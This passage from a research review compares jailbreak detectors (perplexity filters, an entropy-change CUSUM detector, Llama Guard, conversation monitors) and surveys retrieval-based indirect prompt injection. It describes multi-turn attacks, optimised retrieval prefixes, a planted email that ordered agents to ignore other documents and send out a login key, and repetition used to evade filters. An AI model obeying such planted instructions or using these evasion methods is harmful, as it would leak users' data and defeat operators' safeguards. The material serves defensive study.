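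Pratap and colleagues stress that a defence can make a model less safe. With SmoothLLM, the success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03). However, they compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance could easily explain one such result. With the perplexity filter, the success rate on Phi-4 was 11%, 13 percentage points lower than without it, even though the filter flagged nothing. If the filter really had no effect, differences between runs can be almost as large as the increase they attribute to SmoothLLM.

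The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. An attacker who gets a readable prompt past a filter must therefore still get the model to comply.

The same four models were more vulnerable when Pratap and colleagues spread a harmful request over four messages. The attack's success rate ranged from 5% of conversations with OLMo 3.1 to about 76% with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all the single prompts. Each message can be fluent and harmless on its own, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

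A monitor that tracked the whole conversation flagged only 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded. Pratap and colleagues built its decision rule themselves, because the published monitor did not specify one. Half of the runs also scored messages by keywords, which are easy to avoid by rephrasing. The result is therefore weak evidence against conversation monitors in general.

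### Detecting a change along the prompt

A fluent suffix can have the same average perplexity as an ordinary prompt and still differ from the request in front of it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where the text changes. At each position t, their detector measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token,

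Hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when many tokens seem plausible and low when one is almost certain. Perplexity depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next, whereas entropy measures the model's uncertainty before that token appears.

Optimised suffixes tend to keep this uncertainty high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that when a position has many plausible tokens, an attacker can choose among more of them without making the text less fluent. AutoDAN also uses this wider choice.

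The detector works as follows:

1. Measure the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which stays the same from one request to the next.
2. Take the median m of these values and a measure of their spread, s, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from m.
3. For each token of the user's prompt, compute the standardised entropy Zₜ = (Hₜ − m)/s.
4. Add these values up along the prompt, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).
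5. Flag the prompt if the total reaches a threshold h.

This running total is a version of CUSUM, a method for detecting lasting changes in a series of measurements. Suppose the entropy in a 30-token suffix averages half a unit of spread above normal. No single token stands out, but the total rises by about 15. One very uncertain token, four units above normal, adds only 4. The last reset before the alarm also gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

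A long ordinary prompt can also reach a high total by chance, since its ups and downs don't cancel exactly. The threshold therefore has to suit the length of the prompts a service receives, as well as its model and system prompt.

### Results at equal perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts for each of six models. The attacks came from GCG, AutoDAN, Liu's AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. To make the task hard for perplexity filters, they chose ordinary prompts with the same distribution of perplexities as the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts.

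The next table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random ordinary prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For windowed perplexity, the table uses the window length with the best F1 score on each model. (F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight.)

| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Entropy changes |
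|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity could not distinguish attacks from benign prompts because the benchmark was designed to match them on that measure. Windowed perplexity still did fairly well, so many attacks contained improbable stretches even when their overall perplexity was normal. The entropy detector did clearly better than windowed perplexity on three models but slightly worse on Vicuna-7B.

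The F1 scores show a similar pattern, at 0.77 to 0.85 for the entropy detector and 0.74 to 0.83 for windowed perplexity. These scores make the detectors look better than they are, because flagging every prompt in this benchmark would give an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

Most of the improvement came from adding up small deviations rather than from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to token negative log-probabilities, from which perplexity is computed, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. A prompt with low overall perplexity can therefore still have signs of an attack in its token probabilities, because averaging over the whole prompt hides much of the evidence. The researchers kept entropy for their main detector because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

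### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured detection and false-positive rates using 724 attacks from GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter and just under 800 ordinary prompts. They varied the perplexity of the ordinary prompts relative to the more fluent attacks, and each time chose new thresholds to get the best F1. The windowed filter used 15-token windows.

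| Perplexity of ordinary prompts | Entropy: attacks flagged | Entropy: ordinary prompts flagged | Windowed: attacks flagged | Windowed: ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

In the last row, the windowed filter flags almost everything. No operator would choose that setting, but it gives the best F1 when a filter barely separates attacks from ordinary prompts and the two are about equally common.

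Even the entropy detector's false-positive rates are too high for blocking prompts outright. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 84% of attacks and flags 29% of ordinary prompts raises about 345 false alarms for each attack it catches. The false-positive rate on a real service could be quite different, since the ordinary prompts in this test were deliberately difficult.

It is also unclear whether speakers of some languages would face more false alarms than others. Half of the ordinary prompts in the main benchmark came from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in several languages, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report results by language. They left Swahili and Finnish out of the second test because the models' tokenizers split text in those languages in extreme ways. A filter based on token statistics could easily go wrong on such text, as Boreiko and colleagues'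 pair-based limit did with Finnish.

The detector also lost its advantage on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the thresholds without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the detector's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. The comparison somewhat favours windowed perplexity, because they picked its best window length separately for each test. Still, choosing the threshold seems to depend a good deal on knowing the attack.

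None of the attacks was designed to evade this detector. An attacker who knew about it could penalise rising entropy during the search, as earlier attackers had penalised perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. Their tests covered only suffixes, not attacks placed at the start of a prompt or in retrieved documents.

### Statistics and trained classifiers

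Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using their detector to decide which prompts to send to a more expensive classifier. They tried this with Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. On its own, the first version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, which implies that it flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. The entropy detector caught a similar share of attacks in the separate test, but with a false-positive rate of at least 18%.

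Llama Guard has an advantage here because it classifies a prompt by the request it contains. Every attack in the test included a harmful request, which the classifier could often recognise whether or not the suffix was fluent.

Running the entropy detector first avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard and reduced the share of attacks caught only slightly, from 85% to 82%. However, Llama Guard then checks only the prompts that the detector flags. All the attacks in this test had optimised suffixes. A human-written jailbreak may cause no lasting change in entropy, so it could bypass both checks. A service that expects such jailbreaks would need to send more of them to Llama Guard.

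Fluency can even be a disadvantage against a classifier. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 tests, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked AutoDAN's readable prompts twice as often as GCG's. But attackers can also optimise against a classifier, as Turbal and colleagues did with Llama Guard. To get past a service that uses both kinds of filter, an attacker needs text that is statistically ordinary and also hides the attacker's purpose.

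The Azure test shows that at least one commercial service screened prompts for harmful content in 2023. The later experiments compare filters in the laboratory and do not establish which ones commercial developers use, so they can't show how much a perplexity check matters to someone attacking a particular service today.

### Text planted for a model to read

Many chatbots and agents look up documents before they answer. A common method converts the user's question and every stored document into embeddings, and gives the model the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. An attacker can plant instructions in one of those documents, hoping the model will follow them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never prompts the model directly.

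The planted text has no effect unless it is retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary questions never retrieved their malicious instructions from any of 11 test collections unless the text was optimised for retrieval. They added a short prefix, chosen to make the planted document's embedding as similar as possible to that of an expected question. The search for this prefix needed only the embeddings, not the weights of any model, and did not penalise disfluent text.

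With a three-token prefix, the planted document appeared among the top five results for 28% of questions on average. Five tokens raised this to 63% and ten tokens to 94%. When several GPT-4o agents worked together on a user's email, combining such a prefix with the expected question and malicious instructions led them to send the attacker a private login key in 80% of trials. That test used a model that is now old and only ten questions about one mailbox.

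Both parts of the planted text were conspicuous. The published example of a prefix is a jumble of topic words and stray punctuation. The instructions after it are in plain English, but they include a claim in capitals that all other documents are poisoned and an order for the agent to ignore them. A perplexity filter might pass those instructions, but a person who read the email would probably be suspicious at once. Fluency alone therefore helps an attacker less against a human reviewer than against a perplexity filter, because the reviewer can also notice what the agent is being told to do.

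Chang and colleagues found that their planted texts had a higher perplexity than clean documents, as one would expect. But repeating the malicious text brought its perplexity below that of the clean documents, and the attack still worked. Repetition has this effect because a language model can predict the second copy from the first. Suppose that a text has a perplexity of 200 and an exact copy after it has a perplexity of only 1.5. The perplexity of the two together is

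√(200 × 1.5) ≈ 17

Chang and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed. Their result is good evidence against filters that average perplexity over a whole document, but a filter that scored short windows would still measure the first copy at its original perplexity. A program could also easily detect exact repetition, and a human reader would find the repeated text stranger than a single copy.

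Whether a person will see the planted text depends on where it is. An email agent may read a message before the user does, so readability may not matter. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in which a malicious email could extract sensitive data without the user doing anything. On a public web page, the text may have to stay up for weeks among readers and moderators who can delete it.

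*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker of this second kind, such as a Wikipedia contributor or a Reddit user who wants to hide a page from AI search. The attacker doesn't know which retrieval model will process the page or what people will ask. Li and colleagues added ten tokens to each document, optimised on a different model to move the document's embedding away from those of likely questions. On one retrieval model, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 25 results fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. On another, the added tokens had hardly any effect.

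The search for these tokens did not reward fluency either. Li and colleagues report that perplexity detection was insufficient against the tokens, as one would expect if the detector averaged over whole documents. They did not test whether human readers would notice the tokens. An editor might well delete a string of unrelated words from a closely watched Wikipedia page, so a fluent sentence with a weaker effect on retrieval could do more damage in the long run.

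Many defences for retrieval systems check search results for malicious instructions or false information. This can catch Chang and colleagues' planted email, which has to appear in the results to work, but not a page that Li and colleagues' attack has pushed out of the results. To find such pages, a defender would have to check documents when someone adds them to the collection or edits them.
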